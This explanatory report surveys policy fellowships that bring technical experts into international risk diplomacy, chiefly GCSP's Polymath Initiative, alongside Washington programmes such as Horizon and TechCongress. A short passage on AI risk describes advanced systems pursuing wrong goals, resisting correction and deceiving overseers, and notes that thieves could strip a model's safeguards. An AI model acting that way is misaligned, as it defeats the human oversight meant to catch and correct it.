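# Fellowships that bring AI, cybersecurity and synthetic biology experts into international policy on existential risk

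## What these fellowships are and why they exist

A policy fellowship is a temporary, funded position that gives someone from outside government experience of policy work. A few prepare technical fellows, people trained in science or engineering rather than policy or diplomacy, to work with diplomats and officials on dangers that could kill very large numbers of people or end humanity. These fellows come mainly from AI, cybersecurity (protecting computer systems from attack) and synthetic biology (designing and building organisms or their parts, often by writing new DNA). The clearest international example is the Polymath Initiative of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation that trains diplomats, military officers and officials. Larger programmes, most of them in Washington, place technical people in national government.

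GCSP launched its programme in 2021 to counter what it calls "silo thinking". According to GCSP's *The Polymath Initiative*, scientists too often develop technologies without concern for policy, and policies fail to keep pace. Few people can explain science to policymakers and policy to scientists. GCSP wants more of these people, whom it calls "translators".

An institute that offers training has a reason to find that people need it, so it helps that others in Geneva describe the same gap. *Trusted Spaces for Science, Technology and Diplomacy* (2025), from the United Nations University's policy research centre (UNU-CPR), argues that diplomats have no structured access to expertise and scientists lack clear ways into diplomatic processes. It adds that scientists' insights rarely arrive when diplomats need them. But UNU-CPR has a similar interest, since it runs its own briefings for diplomats,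 and neither organisation gives a measure of how large the gap is or how much harm it does.

The word "fellowship" covers several different arrangements. In a placement fellowship, the fellow works full-time inside a government office, legislature or think tank. In a research fellowship, the fellow works on a supervised policy research project, usually for a few months. An affiliation fellowship is a part-time link to a policy institute, held alongside the fellow's existing job. The Polymath Initiative is one of these, and its fellows have mostly been working academics. Organisers also use the word for short courses, which last days or weeks and often train diplomats. Anyone comparing programmes has to check which kind each one is, because someone who spent a year in a ministry and someone who attended a week of lectures can both be called former fellows. The office or institute where a fellow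 works is called the host.

### The risks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover. American law defines the term more narrowly. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, counts only outcomes that would result in extinction.

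A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as a pandemic that kills many millions, and the term includes existential risks. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in their assessment for the US government, apply the term to incidents that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at a global scale". An earlier US Senate text of the related legislation listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies as possible catastrophic risks.

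The distinction between the two terms seldom affects a fellow's daily work in Geneva, because diplomats negotiate about weapons and disease and hardly ever about extinction itself. GCSP describes the Polymath Initiative in terms of security, ethics and governance. Talk of catastrophe comes from particular fellows, such as the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who has written for GCSP on catastrophic pandemics.

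The emerging technologies are hard to regulate because they are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. GCSP's *The Good, the Bad and The Ugly* (2021) summarises the programme's public presentation, where the first three fellows discussed the benefits and risks of their own fields. Synthetic biology had made it possible to turn the genetic sequence of a new virus into a COVID-19 vaccine candidate within days, but research on viruses could also cause a dangerous spillover. Banning the whole field would prevent the development of such vaccines, so rules have to distinguish between uses, materials or actors, which requires technical knowledge.

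AI could lead to catastrophe in two ways. People can use a capable system to do harm they could not do unaided, or the system itself can cause the harm. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot be certain what goals a system has learned. A system more capable than its overseers might pursue the wrong goals and resist correction. Researchers disagree about how likely that is, but it has become an ordinary subject for briefings in Geneva. In June 2026, UNU-CPR's briefing series covered deception by advanced AI systems and the verification of frontier models, the most capable ones.

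Cybersecurity is a less obvious fit for the list. Few people argue that a cyber attack alone would end humanity, but an attack on electricity, water or hospital systems could kill many people, and because much of the world runs the same software, a single flaw can expose thousands of organisations at once. The better reason for including the field is that poor security can make other dangers worse. Nuclear command systems, laboratories that hold sensitive biological data and companies that hold the strongest AI models all depend on computers. Someone who steals a model may also be able to remove its maker's safeguards.

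Synthetic biology raises concern because pathogens copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, whose size limits the damage it can do, a contagious organism does more damage the further it spreads. An outbreak can start with a laboratory accident as well as an attack. The tools for reading and writing DNA have also become much cheaper, so more people could now cause grave harm, by mistake or on purpose.

The overlap between these fields is clearest where AI helps design biological material. In August 2026, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil opened a meeting on biological weapons by pointing to recent reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from the meeting, Meyer saw both new security challenges and openings for medicine. AI can also help both attackers and defenders find flaws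 in software. To judge the biological risks, a biologist has to know what AI models can do and an AI researcher has to know which steps in the biology are hard, but few people know both.

### How states make rules together

There is no world legislature to act on such warnings. States make international rules by agreeing on a text, which they negotiate through diplomats acting on instructions from their capitals. A United Nations handbook from about 2003 describes the usual process. A chair, a group of states or the secretariat prepares a draft. Delegates go through it from start to finish and propose deletions and additions, with disputed words marked by square brackets. Over further sessions they remove the brackets as they reach agreement, and some check with their ministries how far they may compromise. The result may be a declaration with no legal force or a treaty, which binds only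 the states that ratify it.

A diplomat therefore has limited freedom to change position. A scientist may convince the diplomat without changing the country's position, because a ministry at home sets it.

Much also depends on the decision rule. The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, but many disarmament forums work by consensus, so a text passes only if no state objects.

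Staffing is a further constraint. States deal with the international organisations in Geneva through permanent missions, which resemble embassies. Global Challenges' *Diplomacy Today* (2025) counts 4,062 people working in the missions of 183 states in 2024, an average of about 22 per state. Some states have far fewer. The Maldives has five diplomats in Geneva, according to Swissinfo's *Small island states punch above their weight at UN Human Rights Council*, and they handle the UN, the city's other international bodies and relations with five countries, including Turkey and Morocco. The Marshall Islands had two, and more than a third of the 39 small island developing states had no mission there. At the August 2026 meeting on biological weapons, five working groups met in parallel on one day, and CBW Events reports that some smaller delegations, several with only one person available, privately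 admitted that they could not follow everything.

Expertise can help a delegation in that position. The United Nations' *Fundamentals of Negotiation*, a guide to conference diplomacy, lists a delegation's grasp of the issues as a source of power, along with hard work and a talent for proposals that others like, though it notes that powerful countries can brief their delegates well and send more of them. It also says that conferences have the most trouble with issues where governments' aims strongly conflict, as two negotiations now under way in Geneva show.

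One concerns the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. It has no formal system for verifying that members comply. Negotiations on a protocol to strengthen it began in the 1990s and stopped in 2001. Members didn't set up a working group to try again until 2022. The group covers seven topics, including verification, scientific developments and help for states under attack. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of its draft report.

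The talks have made less progress than that figure suggests. Delegates have accepted the finished paragraphs only provisionally (ad referendum), so no state has to stand by them if the whole document fails. The unfinished text includes disputes that go back decades, above all over trade. Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological materials and equipment, while exporting countries want to keep the decision to themselves. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States resisted wording on who may pay into a fund for cooperation. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the working group's next session for 7 to 11 December 2026, the last before the group reports to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole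 process could implode.

The other negotiation is about autonomous weapons, which, once a person activates them, select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. Not all of them use AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Whether or not these weapons are an existential threat, the talks show how states behave when they try to write rules for a fast-moving military technology. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members first took up the subject in 2013 and held expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Under a later mandate, a group of governmental experts worked out elements of a possible instrument, and a United Nations transcript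 records that the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The members then met in November to decide what to do with it. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted to open negotiations on a set of rules. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, and the delegates reached a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. They will spend two years developing an instrument. It is still undecided whether the instrument will be binding, and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts are to make a recommendation on that too.

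The conference settled on the verb "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", as its president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough. The weapons convention has 128 parties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), and any one of them can block a decision.

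Political disagreement was a bigger obstacle than lack of scientific knowledge in both places. The experts on autonomous weapons had agreed on their elements by September, and the fight in November was over whether the large military powers would accept binding limits. At the BWC in August, several paragraphs on a new scientific advisory body went through while the dispute over trade continued. So the lack of knowledge that GCSP identifies explains part of the lag between technology and policy, but probably the smaller part in these two cases. Good technical advice can help a delegate catch a definition that will be out of date in three years, or an inspection clause that no laboratory could apply, but it is unlikely to make a government want a treaty that it has decided against. The prospects look better on newer subjects, where governments have not yet fixed their positions.

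### Forerunners

Scientists were working on parts of this problem long before 2021. In July 1957 twenty-two of them, including seven Americans and three Soviet citizens, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for such a conference in a manifesto on nuclear weapons. Scientists from hostile blocs attended the Pugwash conferences as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, so they could try out ideas that no government had endorsed. Their discussions laid groundwork for the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 and later for the BWC. Western critics accused the Soviet side of using the meetings for propaganda. Joseph Rotblat, one of the founders, granted that a few Soviet participants had plainly come to push the party line, but thought most were genuine scientists. Pugwash brought together people who were already established,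 and did not offer younger scientists salaries or posts in ministries.

In 1973, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) began a fellowship that placed scientists in the offices of the US Congress. Its purpose was domestic, to help legislators who had to vote on technical questions with few scientists on their staff. Many of the Washington programmes that now deal with AI and biosecurity follow its pattern.

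The United Nations trained diplomats in disarmament instead of bringing scientists into diplomacy. In 1978 the General Assembly, at its first special session on disarmament, decided to create fellowships for young diplomats and officials, especially from developing countries, and the first group started in 1979. Many governments were sending people to arms talks who had never studied the subject.

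The Polymath Initiative borrows from all of these. Its setting is international, like Pugwash's, and its fellows are working scientists who are learning about policy, like AAAS fellows. They spend much of their first year in courses and workshops at an institute that also teaches diplomats. The mixture of fields is newer. GCSP appoints specialists in AI, cybersecurity, synthetic biology and neurotechnology (devices that read or alter activity in the brain) to the same programme because it believes that contact between them will produce "polymath thinking".

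The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank that trains diplomats, also started in 2021 and planned to work on global catastrophic risks in general. But by 2023 it had narrowed its work to AI, which it had come to see as one of the most consequential technologies of the time, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. GCSP's broader mix of fields suits a problem like AI-assisted biological design, which no single discipline covers. It is harder to see what a synthetic biologist preparing for a BWC meeting gains from a colleague who works on brain implants.

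## The Polymath Initiative in Geneva

The Polymath Initiative has had ten fellows in five and a half years, including the four GCSP currently lists. Fellows keep their outside jobs during the two-year fellowship and learn about diplomacy mainly by joining activities that GCSP already runs for officials.

Those activities are much older than the programme. In its course catalogue, GCSP (2024) traces its origins to the 1985 Geneva summit, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed the arms race. The summit convinced the Swiss government that it needed more disarmament expertise, so it designed a nine-month course for officials, which also suited officials from other countries. When GCSP began the Polymath Initiative, it was already teaching the officials it wanted scientists to meet.

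### Two years, step by step

GCSP dates the launch to May 2021 but first presented the programme publicly at an online panel on 7 December, when all three of the first fellows already held their posts. Jean-Marc Rickli, an international relations scholar who founded the programme and still runs it, moderated the panel.

GCSP asks candidates for deep technical expertise in one of the programme's fields, a wish to learn about that field's ethics, governance and security, and a willingness to explain it to non-specialists. It does not ask for policy experience.

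In the first year, fellows attend and contribute to GCSP's workshops, events and courses, and may lecture at some of them. In the second year, they can also write for GCSP's publications. GCSP describes this as an opportunity and does not seem to enforce the timetable. The first paper by a fellow came out in June 2022, thirteen months after the launch, and another member of that first group published with GCSP in October 2023, when the fellowship was ending or had just ended.

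Fellows can also draw on GCSP's network of experts and former fellows throughout the two years. For a laboratory scientist, this network may be the hardest part of the fellowship to get elsewhere. GCSP's *Former Fellows* lists former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane and former Polish foreign minister Adam Daniel Rotfeld, along with many ambassadors and several generals. They held other kinds of GCSP fellowship, since the Polymath Initiative is a small part of the wider Global Fellowship Initiative. According to GCSP's *Experts*, the wider scheme takes digital and hybrid fellows as well as resident ones, so a Polymath fellow does not have to live in Geneva.

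The programme has few staff. Tobias Knappe coordinates it and previously helped run GCSP's executive courses and a research project on how foreign ministries think about the future, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tobias Knappe*. Rickli provides much of its connection to diplomacy. He represents GCSP at the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Jean-Marc Rickli*. He also co-chairs a working group on new security threats in the Partnership for Peace Consortium, a NATO-linked network of defence academies and institutes.

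With that working group, the Polymath Initiative held panels at two international conferences on the responsible military use of AI. The 2023 panel was about swarms, which are large groups of drones or other machines that coordinate, and the 2024 panel was about combining AI with other technologies. Governments take part in these conferences, so attending them brings the programme closer to real diplomacy than classroom teaching does. But the programme relies heavily on its founder's appointments and could lose much of its access if he left.

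### The fellows

| Years | Field | Fellow | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | Synthetic biology | Kevin Esvelt | Assistant professor, MIT Media Lab |
| 2021–2023 | AI | Sandra Scott-Hayward | Senior lecturer, Queen's University Belfast |
| 2021–2023 | Neurotechnology | Ricardo Chavarriaga | Head of the Swiss office of CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, and senior researcher, Zürich University of Applied Sciences |
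| 2023–2025 | AI | Barry O'Sullivan | Professor, University College Cork |
| 2023–2025 | Synthetic biology | Kate Adamala | Assistant professor, University of Minnesota |
| 2023–2025 | Neurotechnology | Renaud Jolivet | Professor, Maastricht University |
| Probably 2025–2027 | AI | Nicole Nichols | Distinguished engineer, Palo Alto Networks |
| Probably 2025–2027 | Cybersecurity | Fred Heiding | Executive director, Menlo Park Intelligence, and researcher, University of California, Berkeley |
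| Probably 2025–2027 | Neurotechnology | Katherine Bassil | Assistant professor of neuroethics, University Medical Center Utrecht |
| Probably 2025–2027 | Synthetic biology | Alexandre Persat | Associate professor, EPFL, the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne |

GCSP's programme page names the first two groups of fellows but not the 2025–2027 group. The last four names, Dr Nicole Nichols, Dr Fred Heiding, Dr Katherine Bassil and Dr Alexandre Persat, are those of people GCSP profiles as current Polymath fellows. They match the number of positions for those years, but none of the profiles gives dates. GCSP's lists also conflict. In April 2026 its list of former fellows included Nichols and Heiding, but its directory the next month had both as current, and Heiding's profile still described him as a current fellow in December. Most likely, the list of former fellows is wrong and these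 four are the 2025–2027 group. GCSP could settle the matter by adding their names to the programme page.

Neurotechnology has been one of the fields from the start. This may be partly because of Rickli's research, as he was writing about neurotechnology and future warfare in 2020, before the programme began. That would help to explain why the programme covers brain implants but has no position for nuclear weapons, which would be a more obvious choice if the aim were to cover the largest risks.

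Cybersecurity became a separate position only in the third group, but Scott-Hayward had already worked on it while holding the AI position. Her two GCSP papers were about the security of AI-based security systems and of communications networks that run through satellites and other craft above the ground. Nichols, the current AI fellow, works on the security of machine learning, so half of the current fellows are security specialists. None of the four profiles mentions research on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

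Unlike most of the ten, Nichols works for a large company. She held senior roles at Apple and Microsoft before joining Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company. Companies build most of the strongest AI systems, so a programme that recruited only professors would miss many of the people whose habits it hopes to change. A company employee also brings her employer's interests to the discussions, so the diplomats she meets should know who she works for.

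### What $20,000 a year can buy

The Didier and Martine Primat Foundation, a Swiss charity that supports education about global problems caused by human activity, funded the first three positions. Florence Rossetti, a former secretary general of the foundation, has been a GCSP fellow in a separate scheme for executives.

GCSP credits the foundation with funding two positions for 2025–2027 and the Long-Term Future Fund with funding the other two. The fund was part of EA Funds, a grant-maker linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. Most of its grants were small, and many went to individuals working on AI safety. Critics and defenders have since argued over such funders' influence on policy.

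An aggregator of charitable grants lists a $120,000 payment from the fund in April 2024 for three Polymath fellows, but GCSP says the fund pays for two positions that began in 2025. The plan may have shrunk from three positions to two, the money may have helped pay for the three fellows already in post at the time, or there may have been two separate grants.

The fund's own reporting does not resolve this. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a handful of the 141 grants that the fund paid in those eleven months, and GCSP's is not among them. A payment made in April would fall outside the period. Thirteen recipients, who together got $529,819, also asked the fund to leave them out of its public reports, so a missing entry would prove little. The $120,000 figure remains unconfirmed until someone matches it to an entry in the fund's grants database.

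It still allows a rough calculation. If the whole sum went to three fellows, each received $40,000, or $20,000 a year over two years. If it went to only two, each received $60,000, or $30,000 a year. Any money that GCSP spent on flights, hotels or staff would reduce these figures.

If employing a professor costs a university $160,000 a year, including pension and overheads, $20,000 buys an eighth of the professor's time, or about five hours a week or 29 working days a year. Real costs vary widely by country and rank. One week-long course, two conferences and a policy paper would use up most of that time. At $30,000 a year, the fellow could give seven and a half hours a week. A senior engineer at a technology company probably costs more than a professor, so the same money would buy fewer hours.

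For comparison, the fund gave Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, $121,575 for one year's work. Of that, $71,000 was his stipend and the rest went on contractors and other expenses. Zhang and colleagues called the grant fairly cheap for what Miles had achieved. The Polymath grant, for almost the same amount, would have supported three people for two years, which is possible only if their employers keep paying them. GCSP therefore could not easily make its programme full-time, because the fellowship would then have to cover salaries.

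This arrangement allows a small institute to attract a tenured professor who would never resign to spend a year in Geneva, and a failed appointment costs little. But the university pays for seven-eighths of the fellow's time and has first claim on it. When teaching or a grant deadline clashes with a diplomatic meeting, the fellow will usually miss the meeting.

GCSP will also need to replace one of its two funders, the Long-Term Future Fund. EA Funds announced in August 2026 that it was closing the fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its managers had decided to step back and thought it right to close the fund rather than hand it on, because donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money well.

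The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is a poor match for the Polymath Initiative. EA Funds plans to support biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI, at least for now. A position in AI might qualify, as might one in synthetic biology if the fellow worked on AI-assisted design, but one in neurotechnology seems unlikely to. Grant size is less of a problem, because grants will typically run up to $150,000, enough for another payment of $120,000.

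The new fund's purpose may be a bigger obstacle. It is meant for new projects, and a fourth round of a programme that will be six years old in 2027 may not count as new. EA Funds also argues that the field has plenty of fellowships and courses but not enough help for people starting organisations. GCSP would have to persuade EA Funds that training scientists for diplomacy is an exception. If it can't, and no other donor steps in, the next group could fall from four fellows to two.

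### Why not just invite a speaker?

A Polymath fellowship costs $40,000, so it has to offer something that a lecture or a single trip cannot. GCSP could invite a synthetic biologist to give diplomats the same facts about viruses and DNA in a lecture for much less money. Attending a negotiation can be cheap too. Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* lists a $1,702 grant for Riya Sharma to attend the BWC working group in 2023, talk to countries' representatives about transparency and work on a related research project. The fellowship costs more than twenty times as much as that grant.

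Above all, the initiative can give fellows a chance to learn from officials. Speakers usually prepare their material before they know what the audience needs, and leave without finding out how it was used. A fellow who returns several times can learn that a proposal failed because a ministry had ruled it out years ago, or that delegations have long disagreed over a word whose meaning is clear in the laboratory. The fellow can then explain the science differently next time. Officials are also more likely to call someone they have met several times than someone who gave a single presentation.

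Writing for GCSP adds to this. A policy paper has to include recommendations for governments, which most scientific papers don't, and GCSP's editors know how officials read. Diplomats can also send the paper to their capitals.

These benefits depend on fellows attending in person, but GCSP's programme description sets no minimum number of days. Persat works an hour away in Lausanne, while Adamala had to travel from Minnesota and Esvelt from Massachusetts. Apart from the title, a fellow who attends a course by video and flies in once a year gets little more than an invited speaker does. Anyone considering joining or funding the programme would benefit from asking about earlier fellows' attendance before asking about their publications.

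The design also leaves part of the original problem unaddressed, because diplomats often need an answer during a negotiation, when a delegation has a few hours to decide whether it can accept a definition. Scheduled courses are not designed for that, although a diplomat who knows a fellow personally may still call for help. UNU-CPR and the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, an organisation that connects researchers with international bodies in the city, offer diplomats scientific input on the subjects they are dealing with and access to a network of practitioners. That approach looks better suited to urgent questions, while GCSP's may be better for scientists who need time to learn how diplomacy works before their advice is useful.

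GCSP's second aim, which a speaker could hardly serve, is for fellows to become influential in their own scientific communities and encourage colleagues to think about the ethics and security of their work. This is a good argument for leaving fellows in their jobs, because a biologist who moves to a ministry soon stops reviewing papers and supervising students, while one who stays can change what happens in a laboratory. Adamala, for example, helped to found Build-a-Cell, an international community of researchers trying to make synthetic cells, according to GCSP's *Dr Kate Adamala*. Any evidence of success will be in universities and companies, so counting meetings with diplomats won't measure it.

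### The record so far

GCSP has published at least six papers by Polymath fellows.

| Published | Fellow | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Scott-Hayward | *Securing AI-Based Security Systems* |
| November 2022 | Esvelt | *Delay, Detect, Defend* |
| April 2023 | Chavarriaga, with Rickli and Federico Mantellassi | *Neurotechnologies: The New Frontier for International Governance* |
| October 2023 | Esvelt and colleagues | *Securing Civilisation against Catastrophic Pandemics* |
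| January 2024 | Scott-Hayward | *Critical International Infrastructure* |
| August 2025 | Jolivet | An analysis of neurotechnology, security and drone warfare |

The first group wrote five of the six papers. Jolivet (2025) came out at the end of the second group's term, in a special Polymath series that Rickli edits and the Primat Foundation supports. The two papers on pandemics deal most directly with catastrophic risk.

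The publication list on GCSP's programme page is much longer than this, but it overstates what the fellowships produced. At least ten entries date from 2018 to 2020, before the programme existed, and Rickli wrote or co-wrote all of them. Others are by GCSP staff, including short introductions to AI, neurotechnology and synthetic biology that Mantellassi wrote in April 2022. One paper that Chavarriaga co-wrote appeared in June 2021, a month after the launch, so work on it must have begun earlier.

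GCSP's programme page gives no evidence of results beyond publications and events. It includes no evaluation, no account of what fellows did afterwards and no example of an official who used their advice. The programme may still have influenced policy, since diplomats rarely say publicly where an idea came from and some of the most useful conversations may have been private.

Even good results would be hard to credit to the fellowship, because GCSP has often chosen people who were already doing what it hopes to teach. Esvelt invented a form of gene drive, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a wild species. According to GCSP's *Dr Kevin M. Esvelt*, he and his colleagues described it publicly and called for safeguards before they tested it. He did this years before the programme began. Jolivet had sat on the boards of European science organisations, and during his fellowship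 he published an article on lessons from his first decade in European science policy. Heiding already briefs the US Congress regularly, and Bassil is a neuroscientist who moved into ethics.

Choosing such people may be sensible, since they know enough to use GCSP's contacts quickly, but some of them would probably have advised governments anyway. Persat could be a clearer test of the fellowship's effect. His profile lists engineering, bacterial infections and antibiotic resistance, but no policy work. If by 2028 he is advising a delegation on the BWC, or his colleagues at EPFL have changed how they handle risky experiments because of him, there will be a stronger case for crediting the fellowship than there is for anything Esvelt has done.

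With only ten fellows, GCSP could learn a lot by interviewing each of them and two or three officials they met. It could ask the fellows how many days they spent on the programme, which contacts they still have and what they now do differently in their work. The answers would show whether fellows get the repeated contact with diplomats that justifies funding a fellowship rather than a lecture, though not what would have happened without the programme.

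## Choosing the form of a fellowship

Polymath fellows give GCSP a few hours a week and keep their jobs. Fellows in Washington's placement programmes leave their jobs, move to the capital and take instructions from a government office or a think tank. In return they get a salary and, in the best cases, a seat in meetings that outside advisers rarely attend. Research fellowships take about three months, and some short courses take only a few afternoons.

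### Full-time placements

The Horizon Fellowship has the widest choice of hosts. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, pays specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies to work in federal agencies, Congress or think tanks for up to two years. Its call for the group starting work in 2027, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), has three levels:

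- Junior fellows usually have less than three years of full-time work behind them and no doctorate. Their first term lasts six months, on a salary of $78,000 a year.
- Fellows have a doctorate or at least three years of relevant work. They get twelve months at $130,000.
- Senior fellows, a level Horizon added this year, typically have twelve or more years of experience, including leadership. They get twelve months at $190,000 or more.

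Every fellow also receives $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving. They may all be able to renew for a second term.

Horizon advertises one to two years of funding and quotes salaries as annual rates, but a junior term lasts six months and pays about $39,000. Even a junior fellow who renews gets only one year in total. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks, so anyone who wants to work in an agency or a congressional office has to qualify for a higher level.

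Fellows choose which hosts to approach, with introductions from Horizon, and nearly all find one. After that, Horizon pays and the host directs the work. A donor who supports a fellow out of interest in pandemics therefore cannot stop the host from assigning that fellow to semiconductors.

TechCongress places people only in Congress. Travis Moore founded it after six years on a House member's staff, where he kept facing technical questions and could not find experts to answer them. By early 2026 it had placed 140 technologists, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*, and a class of 16 began that January. It sends equal numbers to Democratic and Republican offices (TechCongress, 2026).

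TechCongress's early-career fellows have two to six years of experience and serve from January to October. TechCongress (2026) advertises their pay as $78,000 a year, which comes to about $65,000 for the ten months. Senior fellows have at least eight years of experience, serve the full calendar year and receive $100,600. Fellows spend the first three weeks in orientation and then look for an office to work in. The official timetable allows three weeks for this search, but in 2026 it ran through February and March. An early-career fellow may therefore have only seven or eight months for policy work in an office.

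According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, many fellows spend their days reading bills, following the news, meeting interested groups and advising other staff. Some help organise hearings or write oversight letters. Fellows rarely get a law passed during their term, and TechCongress judges them mainly by what they learn and whether they work out what to do next. That is a fair standard for a programme meant to start careers, but such a programme is a poor fit for a donor who wants a particular law passed.

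A fellow's access depends heavily on the office they join. Victoria Houed, a 2019 applicant who hoped to work on consumer protection, joined the office of the Speaker of the House, where she worked on a broadband bill and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. She told Roll Call that rank, committee seats and length of service counted for more in Congress than good ideas. A fellow who works for a junior member of the minority party has much less influence, despite having the same title.

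The AI Rapid Response Fellowship is for people who can do the job on arrival. Horizon launched it in June 2026, after the White House issued an executive order and a national security memorandum on AI. Fellows work full-time on AI security in executive branch offices. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists pay of $170,000 to $200,000 or more for people with roughly two to six years of relevant experience, and $250,000 or more for those with ten to fifteen. It doesn't specify how long the fellowship lasts. Applicants must be US citizens, and Horizon prefers people who hold or have held a security clearance.

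These salaries differ more than the jobs do. An engineer with twelve years of experience, some of it in management, might earn $100,600 at TechCongress, $190,000 as a senior Horizon fellow or $250,000 in the Rapid Response programme. TechCongress still fills its places despite the lower pay. Moore recalls that people in Silicon Valley doubted that anyone would give up a high salary to work in a congressional office, but the programme has had 140 fellows, which suggests that enough people will. Higher salaries may still be necessary to recruit someone who has a mortgage and a security clearance and whom an agency needs within weeks.

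According to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, some agencies with important duties under the new directives have at most a handful of full-time AI staff. An extra person can matter a great deal there. But full clearance for intelligence work can take a year or more, which is a problem for a programme meant to work quickly. The programme can avoid this delay only by recruiting people who already have clearance or by placing fellows in offices that do unclassified work, such as parts of the Treasury and the Commerce Department.

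The choice of agency matters even more for someone interested in diplomacy. The executive order does not mention the State Department, and the memorandum gives it one formal task, which is to help write a strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI. Most Rapid Response fellows will probably work on domestic cyber defence and testing models. A fellow who wants to work on international agreements would do better to ask for a placement on the State Department's arms control and international security side, which includes a new Bureau of Emerging Threats.

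The National Academies' *Biotechnology Regulatory Fellowship Program* is a shorter alternative for biologists, bringing early-career people to Washington for six months of full-time work. It covers the regulation of new products, so it is closer to drug and crop approval than to biological weapons.

### Three months of research

GovAI, a think tank that studies policy questions raised by advanced AI, runs research fellowships in London and Washington. The next rounds in both cities run from 18 January to 9 April 2027. Fellows spend the first two weeks reading widely in the field, then agree on a research question with a supervisor and write a report, an article or a shorter piece. They also attend seminars and question-and-answer sessions with specialists.

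GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, in London, pays £12,000, and GovAI can sponsor a visa. Its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* pays $21,000 but is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States. Both accept people with a wide range of experience, and the Washington programme considers promising undergraduates. Senior people can sometimes negotiate different terms in London. Congressional staffers and think-tank researchers may be able to do the Washington fellowship part-time. The Washington programme is small. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 16 fellows.

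The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, expects to host up to 45 fellows from 22 February to 14 May 2027. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers $18,000 to fellows and $24,000 to senior fellows, plus $3,000 for those who work from Washington or London. The rest work remotely after two weeks together in Washington. Fellows on the research track write a substantial piece of analysis, while those on the applied track might run a workshop, help assess grant applications or contribute to a memo.

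IAPS does not expect technical expertise, so many of its fellows are not technical fellows in the sense used here. They are not all young, either. One recent fellow had been a principal deputy assistant secretary of the US Army. Another, Kevin Cutright, is a retired lieutenant colonel. According to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, he works on generative AI and military judgement at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute. Hosts outside IAPS can therefore benefit from the programme too.

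More than half of the last IAPS group extended their fellowships by four to twelve weeks. They may have needed more time to finish their projects or to find their next job. Either way, an organiser who copies the three-month format should set aside money for extensions.

Research fellowships save donors money because they are short; their monthly stipends are not especially low. GovAI's Washington stipend works out at $7,000 a month, slightly more than the $6,500 that an early-career TechCongress fellow receives. The short length also reduces the risk for fellows, who can try policy work without giving up a year.

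The drawback of a research fellowship is that fellows have no post in government. They reach decision-makers through their publications and their supervisors' contacts, although IAPS fellows sometimes review draft legislation. Their closest link to treaty-making is through particular mentors. In 2026, these included Mauricio Baker, who studies how governments could check that others were keeping to an agreement on AI. A good paper on that subject could be useful to negotiators for years, but its author may have left the fellowship months before a delegation has a question about it.

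### Part-time affiliations and short courses

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) runs the *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, which is effectively an affiliation. Fellows work on it for five hours a week from 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027 and can keep their jobs. It pays a $5,000 stipend, plus travel, and suits early- and mid-career people with little policy experience. Each fellow writes a policy memo on one problem with frontier AI and a plan for getting the proposal adopted. FAS edits the memo, provides a mentor and introduces the fellow to officials. An earlier round, in 2025, was much the same but lasted six months.

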